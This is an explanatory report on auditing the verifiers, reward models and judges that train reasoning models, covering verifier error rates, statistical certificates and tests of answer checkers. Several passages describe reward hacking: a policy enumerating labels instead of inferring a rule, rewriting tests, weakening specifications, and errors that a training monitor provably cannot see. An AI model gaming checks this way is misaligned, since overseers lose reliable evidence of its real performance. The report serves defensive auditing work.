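# Auditing the reward models and verifiers that train reasoning models

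## How verifiers and reward models train reasoning models, and what an assurance claim must cover

Reasoning models are large language models that work through a problem in writing, often at great length, before they answer. Developers build this skill largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of the model that made the method popular, describes a run of 10,400 training steps with 512 answers in each, or more than five million answers. People could not grade answers at that rate, so developers use automatic graders, which make mistakes.

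The *policy* is the language model being trained. A *verifier* is a program or model that accepts or rejects an answer, usually by comparing it with a reference answer or by running tests. Training that uses the verifier's verdict as the reward is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). A *reward model* is trained, usually on human preferences between answers, to score an answer. A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to grade answers. Auditing a verifier, reward model or judge means finding out how often it errs, on which answers, and what the policy learns as a result.

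### The training loop

In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues split one round of RLVR into four steps. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt (16 in DeepSeek's run). The verifier scores each answer, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The algorithm compares each score with those of the whole group to calculate the answer's *advantage*. Finally, the update changes the policy's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, weighting each answer by the size of its advantage.

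Many developers use an algorithm named GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. DeepSeek still trains its specialist models with it, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its formula for the advantage is short:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes eight answers, two correct and six wrong, and the verifier accepts both correct answers and one of the wrong ones. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, about +1.29, and each rejected answer gets (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, about −0.77. The right-hand column below gives the advantages the same eight answers would get with an error-free verifier.

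| Answer | Verifier accepts one wrong answer | Verifier makes no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two correct answers | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| The wrong answer in question | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| Each of the other five wrong answers | −0.77 | −0.58 |

So the update reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the correct ones, and it reinforces the correct ones less than it should. The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. The figures here divide by eight, as does the formula in *MedLoc-R1* (2026), a training method for medical images; software that divides by seven gives +1.21 and −0.72. Some variants of GRPO leave out the standard deviation. None of these choices separates the wrong answer from the correct ones, because all three earned the same reward.

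*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, however many of the answers were wrong. The full GRPO objective also limits how much one update can gain from changing an answer's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Both terms depend on the policy's probabilities, not on whether an answer is correct.

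### Kinds of grader

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on this kind of training, makes its main distinction between rewards that a program can check and learned models that approximate the judgement.

Among graders that are programs, an answer checker suits problems with a short final result. It extracts the answer from the policy's text, converts it to a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference answer, using string rules, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. For programming tasks, the usual grader is a test suite, which runs the submitted code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker, such as the one for the language Lean, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. DeepSeek used answer checkers and test suites instead of learned graders for R1's reasoning tasks, because it had seen policies exploit learned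 graders in large training runs.

Essays, medical advice and customer service have no reference answer for a program to match, so developers use neural networks as judges. A judge often works from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual calculation, in which the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. For example, an invented rubric for a medical question might give +5 for advising emergency care, +3 for asking about current medicines and −4 for naming a dangerous dose. An answer that advises emergency care and names the dangerous dose should earn (5 − 4) ÷ 8, or 0.125. If the judge misses the dose, the answer earns 0.625.

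A *process reward model* scores each step in a chain of reasoning. In the loop above, one reward covers a whole answer, so training makes a faulty step more likely when the solution is accepted and a sound step less likely when it is rejected. Step-level scores give a denser signal, but they require a learned model to grade every step.

The preference-trained reward model is the older tool, familiar from chatbot training. To build R1's reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, kept the pairs with a clear average difference, and trained on 66,000 of them. The preferences were therefore those of another language model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains why such a reward model is hard to vouch for in advance. It learns from a finite set of texts, but the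 policy changes during training and writes texts less and less like them, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

For DeepSeek-V4, the company replaced these scalar reward models with a rubric-guided judge. The policy network itself acts as the judge, and it learns to judge and to answer together. DeepSeek credits this arrangement with very robust scoring. However, it makes auditing harder because the judge changes at every update, so the results of testing one checkpoint may not apply to later ones.

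### Where errors enter

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier error and identifies four points where mistakes enter the loop.

The reference answer may be wrong. If the answer key gives 14 and the true answer is 15, a verifier that compares answers to the key without error will still reject 15 and accept 14.

The verifier next extracts the answer from the response. DeepSeek told its policy to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box so that a rule could find it. A policy that solves the problem but writes the answer in a closing sentence may get no reward. Extraction depends heavily on the software's settings, which published work almost never reports, according to *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026).

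The checker itself can also be wrong. String comparison treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. A test suite with no test for an empty list passes code that crashes on one. A judge can misread an answer or mistake a confident opening for a sound argument.

Finally, an assurance claim must cover the policy's access to the checker. A policy that works as an agent, editing files and running programs, may be able to rewrite the tests or read the expected outputs. Proof checkers need protection too. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains models to complete programs and prove that they meet a written specification. A policy could make the proof easy by weakening the specification, so the training system extracts the specification again from each submitted program and requires it to match the original exactly. This check overrides the proof checker's verdict.

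Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, identify infrastructure failure as another source of bad rewards. If the test environment runs out of memory or an outside service does not respond, an answer may score zero regardless of its quality. A sound record distinguishes checks that failed to run from answers that failed the check.

### Error rates and what they leave out

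A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Rad and colleagues, like much of the literature, combine the two into one number, known in statistics as Youden's index:

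J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0 the verdict carries no information about correctness, and below 0 the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one.

A verifier with a good value of J can still reward more wrong answers than correct ones if the policy rarely solves the problems. For example, a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones has J = 0.7. If the policy solves a hard set of problems one time in ten, then 100 of every 1,000 answers are correct. The verifier accepts 80 of those and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so 53% of the rewarded answers are wrong. If the policy improves until half its answers are correct, and the verifier's error rates stay the same, that share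 drops to 11%.

A verifier's error rates may well change during training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of error. A *random* error is independent of the question and the wording of the answer, given whether the answer is correct. The standard model flips each verdict with a fixed probability, and the error rates stay constant throughout training. A *systematic* error depends on the question or the answer. For example, the verifier might accept anything that contains a certain word, or reject correct answers in a certain format. These error rates can change because the policy can learn to produce or avoid the feature that triggers the error.

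The policy cannot control some systematic false positives. For example, a wrong entry in an answer key rewards one wrong answer to one question, and learning that answer brings no reward on other questions. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on the policy as much as on the verifier. An answer that the policy never writes never earns an advantage, so one model may not exploit a flaw that a stronger model would find within hours.

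Measuring any of these rates requires *audit labels*, judgements of correctness that come from outside the verifier under test. Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic problems, where a computer can determine the correct answer, so they could plot both the reward that the flawed verifier gave and the reward that a faultless one would have given. In an ordinary run, only the first curve is visible. A stronger judge can substitute for the faultless verifier, but agreement between two judges does not establish that either is correct, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes about its own comparisons.

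### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning reward without doing the intended task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a definition that goes back to Skalse and colleagues in 2022: a reward is hackable if one policy can earn more of it than another while doing worse at the true task. The paper also shows that RLVR has no built-in resistance to reward hacking, because training maximises the probability of acceptance, averaged over prompts. That average stays the same if accepted wrong answers replace an equal number of the policy's correct ones.

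In one example, the model should infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier tests only whether the submitted rule gives each example its right label. Policies trained on this reward often skip the rule and list the labels one by one, which the verifier accepts. The policy need not plan to cheat for this to happen. Some sampled answers happened to list the labels and earned a positive advantage, so the update made such answers more common.

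### Three claims in one sentence

A developer who says "the verifier was audited" could mean any of the following. The word "audited" also has legal meanings in statutes and among professional auditors.

1. The checker follows its specification.
2. The specification captures the intended task.
3. The model trained on it behaves well.

Whether a checker follows its specification is the narrowest question and the easiest to test. If the specification is "accept any answer equal to the reference", an auditor can give the checker a thousand rewritings of the reference and count the rejections. The result holds only for the software version and settings tested, and for answers like those in the test. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that developers report the checker's false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at both the start and end of training. The claim that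 a checker follows its specification should also cover protection from tampering, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a separate condition, because a checker that the policy has rewritten no longer applies the specification that was tested.

A checker can pass all of that and still reward the wrong thing. In the puzzle example, the verifier did what its designers had specified. Proof checkers show the problem most clearly. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but Gupta and Joshi stress that it cannot certify that the statement expresses the intended problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a training run in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that code meets a written specification. The reward rose quickly over about 200,000 verifier calls, but the paper warns that this measured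 success with the verifier pipeline, "not necessarily semantic progress on the original tasks". A better checker would not fix this, just as a better judge would not fix a rubric that lists the wrong criteria. Someone has to decide what the task is and compare the specification with it. If a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning should fail, a checker that compares only final answers will produce false positives even when it works as designed.

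The claim about the trained model's behaviour does not follow from the other two. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how a system can learn an undesired goal from a correct specification, because that goal and the intended one lead to the same behaviour in training and to different behaviour only later. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a standard case from a video game, in which the agent earned its reward if and only if it collected a coin, exactly as the designers wanted. The agent instead learned to run to the end of the level, a goal that was strongly correlated with collecting the coin during training but not afterwards. A poor audit result also does not by itself show that the trained model behaves badly, because a checker with many random errors may do little more than slow training.

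DeepSeek's first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, shows how hard it can be to say which claim has failed. DeepSeek trained it with rewards from answer checkers and test suites, plus an equally weighted reward for enclosing its reasoning in the prescribed tags, but placed no constraint on the reasoning itself. The model became very good at competition mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. This could be considered a failure of the specification, which did not cover readability, or a side effect that no one would have thought to specify. Either way, the fault was visible only in the model's output, so testing the answer checker would not have revealed it. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted a slight loss of performance.

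## What can be proved about an imperfect verifier, and how many labels it takes

The fault in R1-Zero was visible in its writing, but the reward doesn't reveal when the verifier has accepted a wrong answer. Moya and colleagues work out what can be proved in that case, under the simplifying assumptions that the verifier stays the same throughout training and has no false negatives.

Each answer is then accepted and correct, accepted and wrong, or rejected. The average reward is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. The *error share* is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong.

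### When reward rises while correctness falls

The paper models training as a smooth climb on the average reward, so acceptance can only go up, but correctness can rise or fall. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers and 20% of those are wrong, so 48% of all answers are correct. Training then raises acceptance to 70%. If the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows to 25%, correctness rises to 52.5%, but if it grows to 35%, correctness drops to 45.5% with an identical reward curve.

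Proposition 3.1 gives the general condition. Correctness falls at a given moment exactly when

acceptance × growth rate of the error share > (1 − error share) × growth rate of acceptance

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers overall.

By Proposition 3.2, the error share grows whenever the sum of two terms, *hack bias* and *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive. Hack bias arises because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so their effect grows as the policy writes more of them. This term is never negative. Leakage arises because all answers share the same parameters. Suppose correct answers are more neatly formatted than rejected ones, and accepted errors are neater still. An update that favours neatness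 will then help correct answers against rejected ones, and help accepted errors even more. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it counteracts the bias.

The paper's smallest example has one prompt, one possible answer in each group, and a separate adjustable preference for each answer. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is twice the error share, so the error share grows once it passes one half. Putting numbers into the example's equations gives the rates below, in probability per unit of training time.

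| Correct / accepted error / rejected | Error share | Change in correct answers | Change in accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 20% / 50% | 40%, falling | +0.063 | +0.032 |
| 20% / 30% / 50% | 60%, rising | +0.032 | +0.063 |
| 10% / 70% / 20% | 87.5%, rising | −0.005 | +0.050 |

In the middle row, the error share is growing while accuracy is still rising. Accuracy falls only in the last row, where few rejected answers remain to convert into accepted ones and accepted errors replace correct answers. A growing error share is therefore an early warning that can come well before any fall in accuracy.

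The results of the paper's simulations on small artificial tasks depend on the starting mixture in the same way. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, reward and correctness rose together. At 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, which is hard for an auditor to catch because a check early in the run would have found real progress.

Another experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of answers were correct. Before GRPO, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The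 experiment therefore shows how much training can increase an error that the policy already makes often, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary policies start out that way.

These growth conditions hold exactly only when training follows the gradient continuously. Real training takes finite steps on sampled answers, and GRPO also rescales rewards within each group. The conditions also describe only the direction of change at the current policy, which may reverse later.

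### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues show that a monitor cannot catch the problem by watching the training run alone. Their hypothetical monitor has access to everything that training produces: prompts, answers, verdicts, and the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. It lacks only information about correctness from outside the verifier.

Proposition 4.1 shows that a monitor that reads only the record of a training run cannot distinguish a run in which every accepted answer is correct from one in which some are wrong. The proof compares two such runs with the same verifier, initial policy and random choices. Both draw the same first prompt and sample the same answer, and the verifier returns the same verdict because its output does not depend on whether the answer is actually correct. Both runs therefore make the same update and begin the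 next step with the same policy, and so on to the end. The two records are identical, so the monitor raises the alarm in both runs or in neither. If the monitor makes random choices, its detection rate in one run equals its false-alarm rate in the other.

Knowing that errors exist does not help the monitor find them. In any labelling of the accepted answers that includes both correct answers and errors, the two labels can be swapped. The original and swapped labellings both contain errors and produce the same record, so any conclusion the monitor reaches about a particular answer is right under one and wrong under the other. By Proposition 4.2, the monitor's probability of being wrong about that answer is at least one half under one of the two labellings.

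Proposition 4.3 uses the swap to show that no controller that adjusts each update using only the record can be guaranteed, in both worlds, to make accepted errors rarer without making correct answers rarer. Swapping the labels exchanges the two groups but leaves the controller's adjustment unchanged, so an adjustment that reduces errors in one world reduces correct answers in the other.

GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model does not depend on correctness, so this result applies to it. The paper also shows that a related penalty can do harm. This penalty keeps the relative probability of two accepted answers close to its value in the reference model. If training has already made the policy favour the correct answer more strongly than the reference did, the penalty undoes that improvement.

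The theorems rule out guarantees that hold for every conceivable labelling, including those in which 2 + 2 = 5 counts as correct. Anyone who knows arithmetic can dismiss such labellings, and so can a second language model. Monitors that read a policy's reasoning for signs of cheating may therefore work well, because they bring in knowledge of the task. Any guarantee about them depends on how accurate that knowledge is. The theorems do exclude an assurance case built only from charts of reward, loss and drift, however complete the logging.

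The impossibility results still hold without the assumption of no false negatives. Real verifiers reject many correct answers, but allowing for this only adds to the labellings that a monitor has to tell apart. The condition for growth of the error share also still holds, because it concerns only accepted answers. With false negatives, however, total correctness can fall even as acceptance rises and accepted errors decline. Suppose that 30% of answers are correct and accepted, 20% are correct but rejected, and 10% are accepted errors, and that after some training these figures are 35%, 5% and 8%. The share of correct answers has dropped from 50% to 40%, but an auditor who sampled only accepted answers would report an improvement.

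The assumption of a fixed verifier is harder to defend, because developers patch their checkers, and DeepSeek-V4's judge changes with every update. The growth equations do not cover such runs. The two-worlds argument should still apply to a judge that learns only from the training record, because identical records would change the judge in identical ways. It does not apply when an engineer finds a wrong answer and adds a test for it, because the engineer is supplying outside information about correctness. The paper's remedy, *projected audit correction*, also relies on outside information, because it feeds audit labels into training.

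### What random checks can bound

An auditor draws n accepted answers at random, has an expert label each one, and finds no errors. If the true error share were e, the probability of this result would be (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives a 95% upper confidence bound very close to 3/n. If none reveals an error, 100 labels bound the error share at about 3%, 300 at about 1%, and 3,000 at about 0.1%.

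Each error in the sample increases the number of checks needed. To keep the bound at 1%, the auditor needs 299 checks if the sample contains no errors, 473 if it contains one, and 628 if it contains two.

The calculation assumes that the expert is right and that the checks are independent. Sixteen answers to one prompt with a wrong reference answer share a single fault, so the auditor learns much less from them than from 16 answers to different prompts. A random sample can also miss rare errors that still come up in training. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a particular kind of error that the verifier accepts. A random sample of 300 answers would miss it 97% of the time. In a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, with more than five million answers, it would appear about 530 times even if training never made it more common, and each time it could receive a positive advantage.

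A real audit shows how loose the bounds are at ordinary sample sizes. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained models to disprove false theorems by producing a *witness*, an object that satisfies the theorem's assumptions but not its conclusion. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checking program for each theorem. Such programs rely on shortcuts that are incomplete in theory, so the researchers audited the verdicts instead of the source code. One of them, with graduate training in the relevant mathematics, labelled 177 witnesses from the trained models. The checkers had accepted 101 of these, of which 99 were valid, and rejected the other 76, of which 74 were invalid.

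Of the two witnesses wrongly accepted, one did not contradict the conclusion and the other was a malformed algebraic construction. Zouak and colleagues traced none of the four disputed verdicts to a faulty checking program and found no sign of reward hacking. But 2 errors in 101 leave the error rate uncertain, with an exact binomial 95% interval of 0.24% to 7.0%. Even that interval assumes that the single annotator labeled every witness correctly and that the witnesses are independent, although they came from several models attempting the same pool of 201 test problems.

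The paper calls its 2.0% a "false-accept rate", a phrase that invites confusion with the false-positive rate. It is the error share: 2 of 101 accepted witnesses were wrong. The audit cannot supply the false-positive rate on its own, because the researchers chose how many accepted and how many rejected witnesses to label. The missing ingredient is the acceptance rate:

false-positive rate = wrong and accepted ÷ (wrong and accepted + wrong and rejected)

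The models trained by reinforcement learning passed the checkers on about half of the test problems. At that rate, about 1.0% of all witnesses are wrong but accepted (0.5 × 2/101), and 48.7% are wrong and rejected (0.5 × 74/76). The false-positive rate is therefore about 2.0%, which is close to the error share among accepted witnesses only by coincidence. If the checkers accepted 90% of witnesses and the audit results stayed the same, the false-positive rate would be about 15%, because a strong policy makes few mistakes and the accepted ones can be a large fraction of them.

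The error share measures how much of the reward goes to wrong work, and an auditor can estimate it from a sample of accepted answers alone. The false-positive rate measures how lenient the verifier is, and it is needed to calculate J. To estimate both, the auditor also has to label some rejected answers and record how often the verifier accepts an answer.

### A certificate for training updates

Some recent methods use audit labels to compute a *certificate*, a statistical bound that holds under stated conditions. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies one to training updates. It defines an update as harmful if it pushes in the opposite direction from the update the true label would give, as when it reinforces a wrong answer. Shrinking a harmful update doesn't change its direction, so the method determines whether to apply each update before setting its size.

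A rule scores the evidence for each proposed update. Above one threshold the system accepts the update. In a middle band it appeals to a second verifier and applies the update only if that verifier agrees with sufficient confidence. Otherwise it abstains. The developer fixes a list of candidate rules in advance, runs all of them on calibration records, freezes their decisions, and only then opens the true labels. For each rule the method calculates

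(harmful updates − target risk × applied updates) ÷ n + √( ln(3k/δ) ÷ 2n )

n is the number of labelled records, k is the number of candidate rules, and δ is the permitted probability that the certificate is wrong. The square root is a safety margin for chance. It contains a 3 because three bounds must hold at once for each rule, on risk, coverage (the fraction of updates applied) and the rate of appeals. The method can certify a rule only if the whole expression is zero or less. If no rule qualifies, the system abstains from every update.

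In the main experiment, on GSM8K grade-school mathematics problems, the target risk was 0.08. The chosen rule applied 41.25% of updates, and 6.97% of those were harmful. The paper does not give the number of candidate rules, so this example assumes 20, with 95% confidence. A rule with the same coverage and no harmful updates would leave 0.4125 × 0.08 = 0.033 for the margin. The reported risk leaves only 0.4125 × (0.08 − 0.0697), or about 0.0042.

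| Labelled records | Margin with 20 rules | What the formula can certify at a coverage of 0.4125 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.083 | Nothing |
| 2,000 | 0.042 | Nothing |
| 3,300 | 0.033 | A rule with no harmful updates |
| 196,000 | 0.0042 | A rule with the reported risk of 0.0697 |

The paper reports a GSM8K calibration set of 512 problems. At that size, the margin with 20 rules exceeds 0.08, so the formula could not certify any rule, even one that applied every update and caused no harm. Even with a single candidate rule, the margin is 0.063, nearly twice the room available, and certifying the reported risk would take about 113,000 records. Labelling several answers to each problem would supply more records, but reaching 196,000 from 512 problems would take more than 380 answers per problem.

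The formula is part of the problem because it allows for the most variable data possible, while harmful updates are uncommon. By a normal approximation, a bound suited to rare events would need roughly 15,000 records for the same 20 rules. However, 512 records are too few under any formula. At the reported coverage, they contain about 211 applied updates, so the estimated risk has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.0-point gap between the reported risk and the target.

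Based on the published numbers, the procedure should have abstained from everything, but it did not. Hu and colleagues report that every constraint held in 58 of 60 repeated runs at this target, and in 54 of 60 at a target of 0.06. Six failures in 60 runs is twice the 5% rate that 95% confidence allows, although a procedure with a true failure rate of 5% would fail at least six times about 8% of the time. These counts describe how the rule performed in the tested conditions, but they do not provide a guarantee derived from calibration labels.

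There is better evidence that the rule selects well. The share of harmful updates was 6.97% with the rule, compared with 9.57% when the same fraction of updates, with the same average size, was applied at random. The model trained with the rule answered 73.8% of test questions correctly, compared with 70.1% with random selection. Even a valid certificate would cover only the share of harmful updates in one stage of training. The paper leaves the safety of the final model to separate evaluation.

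### A certificate for released answers

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies the certificate to a model that is already in use. Its running example is a hospital whose AI assistant learns from new cases every week. A program checks each answer for faults such as a wrong dosage or a missing guideline citation, and a contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail the check. The limit must hold at every moment on the hospital's own stream of questions, so an average over many hospitals or a whole year would not satisfy the contract.

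The system samples five answers to each question and uses their agreement as a measure of confidence. It releases an answer only if the confidence passes a threshold, which it picks from a list of 15. To find out which thresholds are safe, it keeps a running bet on each one, starting from a stake of 1. An answer that passes the check increases the stake of every threshold that would have released it, and a failure reduces those stakes. If a threshold is unsafe, the bet on it is fair at best, so the probability that its stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A stake that reaches 1/δ is therefore strong evidence that the threshold is safe. The system can check the stakes after every answer without invalidating this guarantee, which is not true of the fixed-sample bounds above. It releases answers at the most permissive threshold whose stake has reached 1/δ.

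The resulting theorem bounds the failure rate among released answers at every moment simultaneously. The bound is the contractual limit plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of answers released, so an early run of failures can push the rate above the limit without contradicting the theorem.

Strict limits take a long time to certify. With 15 thresholds and δ set to 5%, a stake has to reach 600. Under the paper's betting rule, reaching 600 takes about 2,300 answers in a row without a failure at a 5% limit, and about 105 at a 20% limit. This helps explain why the system starts its bets with calibration data before deployment.

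The method stayed within its limit on all eight benchmarks in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics, but the headline limits ranged from 5% to 25%, and only one benchmark used 5%. In five further tests, with models that continued to train, the limits ranged from 15% to 40%. The abstract describes the method as the only one of ten that both stayed within the limit and kept releasing answers in every test. However, in nine of 16 tests with deliberately unfavourable orderings of the questions, it released nothing. Withholding everything may have been the right response, but it also makes it easier to stay within the limit.

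The guarantee is relative to the verifier, as Khosravi and Huo state, and they leave imperfect verifiers and language-model judges as an open problem. If the hospital's program passes a dangerous answer, that answer still counts as a success under the certificate. A guarantee about truth also requires a bound on the share of passing answers that are wrong. If that share were 7%, the upper end of the interval for the theorem checkers, and 5% of released answers failed the check, almost 12% of released answers could be wrong while the certificate stayed valid (5% plus 7% of the remaining 95%).

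An extension for expensive verifiers offers a way round this. The system checks each answer with some probability, say one in ten, and gives each result ten times the weight. The guarantee remains valid, and the bound on the expected time to certification grows by at most a factor of ten, so the number of checks needed stays about the same but is spread over more answers. However, the proof requires only a pass or a fail from the verifier, so a hospital could have a physician judge the sampled answers instead of the program. The certificate would then concern the physician's judgement, and at a 5% limit it would still require thousands of expert labels.

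### Why certificates lapse

All these bounds describe an average over the answers that one policy writes and one verifier grades. Training changes the policy, so an error that the verifier accepts can be too rare to appear in the audit but become frequent later.

A bound for an old policy can carry over to a new one if the two barely differ. Moya and colleagues use a standard inequality to limit how much the fraction of answers that are accepted errors can change. The limit is √(K/2), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one, a measure of how much their distributions of answers differ. With a divergence of 0.0002, the fraction can change by up to one percentage point, and with 0.02, by up to ten. Zouak and colleagues report a divergence of roughly 0.5 between their trained policy and its starting point. That would allow a change of up to 50 points,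 so an audit of the starting policy would guarantee almost nothing about the trained one.

Khosravi and Huo saw this drift in one test, where a mathematics model continued to train between batches of 100 problems. The most permissive safe threshold dropped three times in eight rounds, and a threshold certified before such a drop may be unsafe after it. Their remedy is to cancel all certificates on a fixed schedule and restart the bets, which they estimate takes 100 to 400 answers each time. For policies that change quickly, they suggest restarting every 200 to 500 answers, so the system could spend much of its time without a certificate.

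A change of task has the same effect. Hu and colleagues applied the rule they had selected on GSM8K, unchanged, to SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. The harmful share of applied updates was 10.67%, above the 8% target and slightly worse than the 10.38% from applying every update. Choosing a new rule with 200 labelled examples from SVAMP lowered the share to 7.37%, although 200 labels are again too few to certify anything with the formula.

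Their method requires a new certificate whenever the policy's answers, the verifier or the task changes, and all the certificates share a single allowance for error. With 20 rules, renewing the certificate after each of the 64 updates in the GSM8K run would take about 5,200 labels each time, or about 330,000 in total, even if no update did harm.

Replacing the verifier requires fewer new labels than changing the policy, because the old audit labels remain true. A developer can run the new version on the stored answers and count its errors immediately. This works only if the audit also labelled rejected answers, since the new version may accept some of them. The labels also become less useful as they are reused. If a developer tries 20 versions on the same answers and keeps the best, its result is partly luck, so the bound must allow for all 20, as the certificate for updates does with its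 candidate rules.

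## Tests of answer checkers and proof checkers

*Metamorphic testing* lets an auditor test an answer checker without the expert labeling that audits usually require. The auditor rewrites a reference answer in a way that certainly preserves its meaning, then submits it as if a policy had written it. If the checker rejects it, that is a false negative. To test for false positives, the auditor instead makes a change that certainly alters the meaning, such as adding one to a whole number.

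### Rewriting the reference answer

In *Where the Verifier Fails* (September 2026), the independent researcher Esther Xin applied 43 such transformations to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four open-source checkers, two of which are settings of one library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify. Xin scored each checker only on the forms of answer it claims to handle. For example, a program that expects the answer already extracted is not penalized for rejecting one that is still boxed.

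| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted, claimed forms only | Accepted, all 31,266 rewritings |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87% |
| Cascade of exact text, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 42% |

The paper describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a spread on identical inputs, but those percentages have different denominators because the checkers claim to support different forms. The right-hand column adds the rejections of unclaimed forms, which the paper lists separately. On identical inputs, the text normaliser no longer ranks first, and the gap between best and worst is still about 45 points. The two Math-Verify settings disagree on 49.9% of the rewritings, so readers can infer little about the reward a policy received from the library's name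 without its settings.

Whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX setting. For example, the setting accepts a correctly typeset 1/2 but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop. These failures are easy to fix, but the 93.0% partly reflects the test's design, because about half of the equivalent rewritings changed only whitespace or punctuation. The setting rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, so it handled sets no better. How much reward each fault takes away during training depends on how often a policy writes such answers, which the audit did not measure.

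The false-positive tests turned up one striking fault. Three checkers rejected every answer that was off by one. The cascade rejected them all when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted them all from 10,000 upward. Its numerical stage accepts an answer if

|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|

For a reference of 9,999, the permitted gap is 0.9999, so an answer that is off by one fails. At 10,000 the permitted gap is 1, so 10,001 passes. At 2,500,000 any answer within 250 passes. The cascade's overall false-positive rate on this test was 16.0% because 206 of the 1,287 reference answers were 10,000 or more. The rate would range from zero on a problem set with every answer below 10,000 to 100% on a set with none below it.

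A policy cannot choose the size of the reference answer, so this fault is harder to exploit than a magic word. The checker could still reward a policy for estimating a large count to four or five digits instead of computing it exactly. Requiring exact equality for whole numbers would remove the problem.

### Counting "no verdict" apart from "reject"

The cascade accepted every equivalent answer for which it returned a verdict. The remaining 12.7% caused crashes or timeouts or could not be parsed, including all 2,062 unreduced fractions and all 634 rewritten sets. The Math-Verify settings always returned a verdict, but it was often wrong.

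Counting a checker's crashes as rejections can make it look safer than it is. Suppose an auditor submits 100 wrong answers in set notation and the checker crashes on all of them. The false-positive rate would be 0%, even though the checker judged none of the answers and may accept wrong ones once an engineer repairs the parser. Xin therefore reports the rate in such cases as "not available" and separately reports the share of inputs that received a verdict.

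The two also need different repairs: a crash calls for a better parser, and a wrong rejection for a better rule of equivalence.

### Where equivalence is not enough

Metamorphic labels are certain only if correctness depends on mathematical meaning alone, but sometimes it also depends on the question. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CompassVerifier* that a checker should reject an equivalent formula when the task was to simplify an expression. If the question asks for 12/36 in lowest terms, "12/36" is wrong even though it equals the reference answer, 1/3. Xin's test counts unreduced fractions as equivalent and doesn't give the checker a question.

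Rewritings also cannot show how often real models write awkward answers. For that, an auditor needs model outputs with labels.

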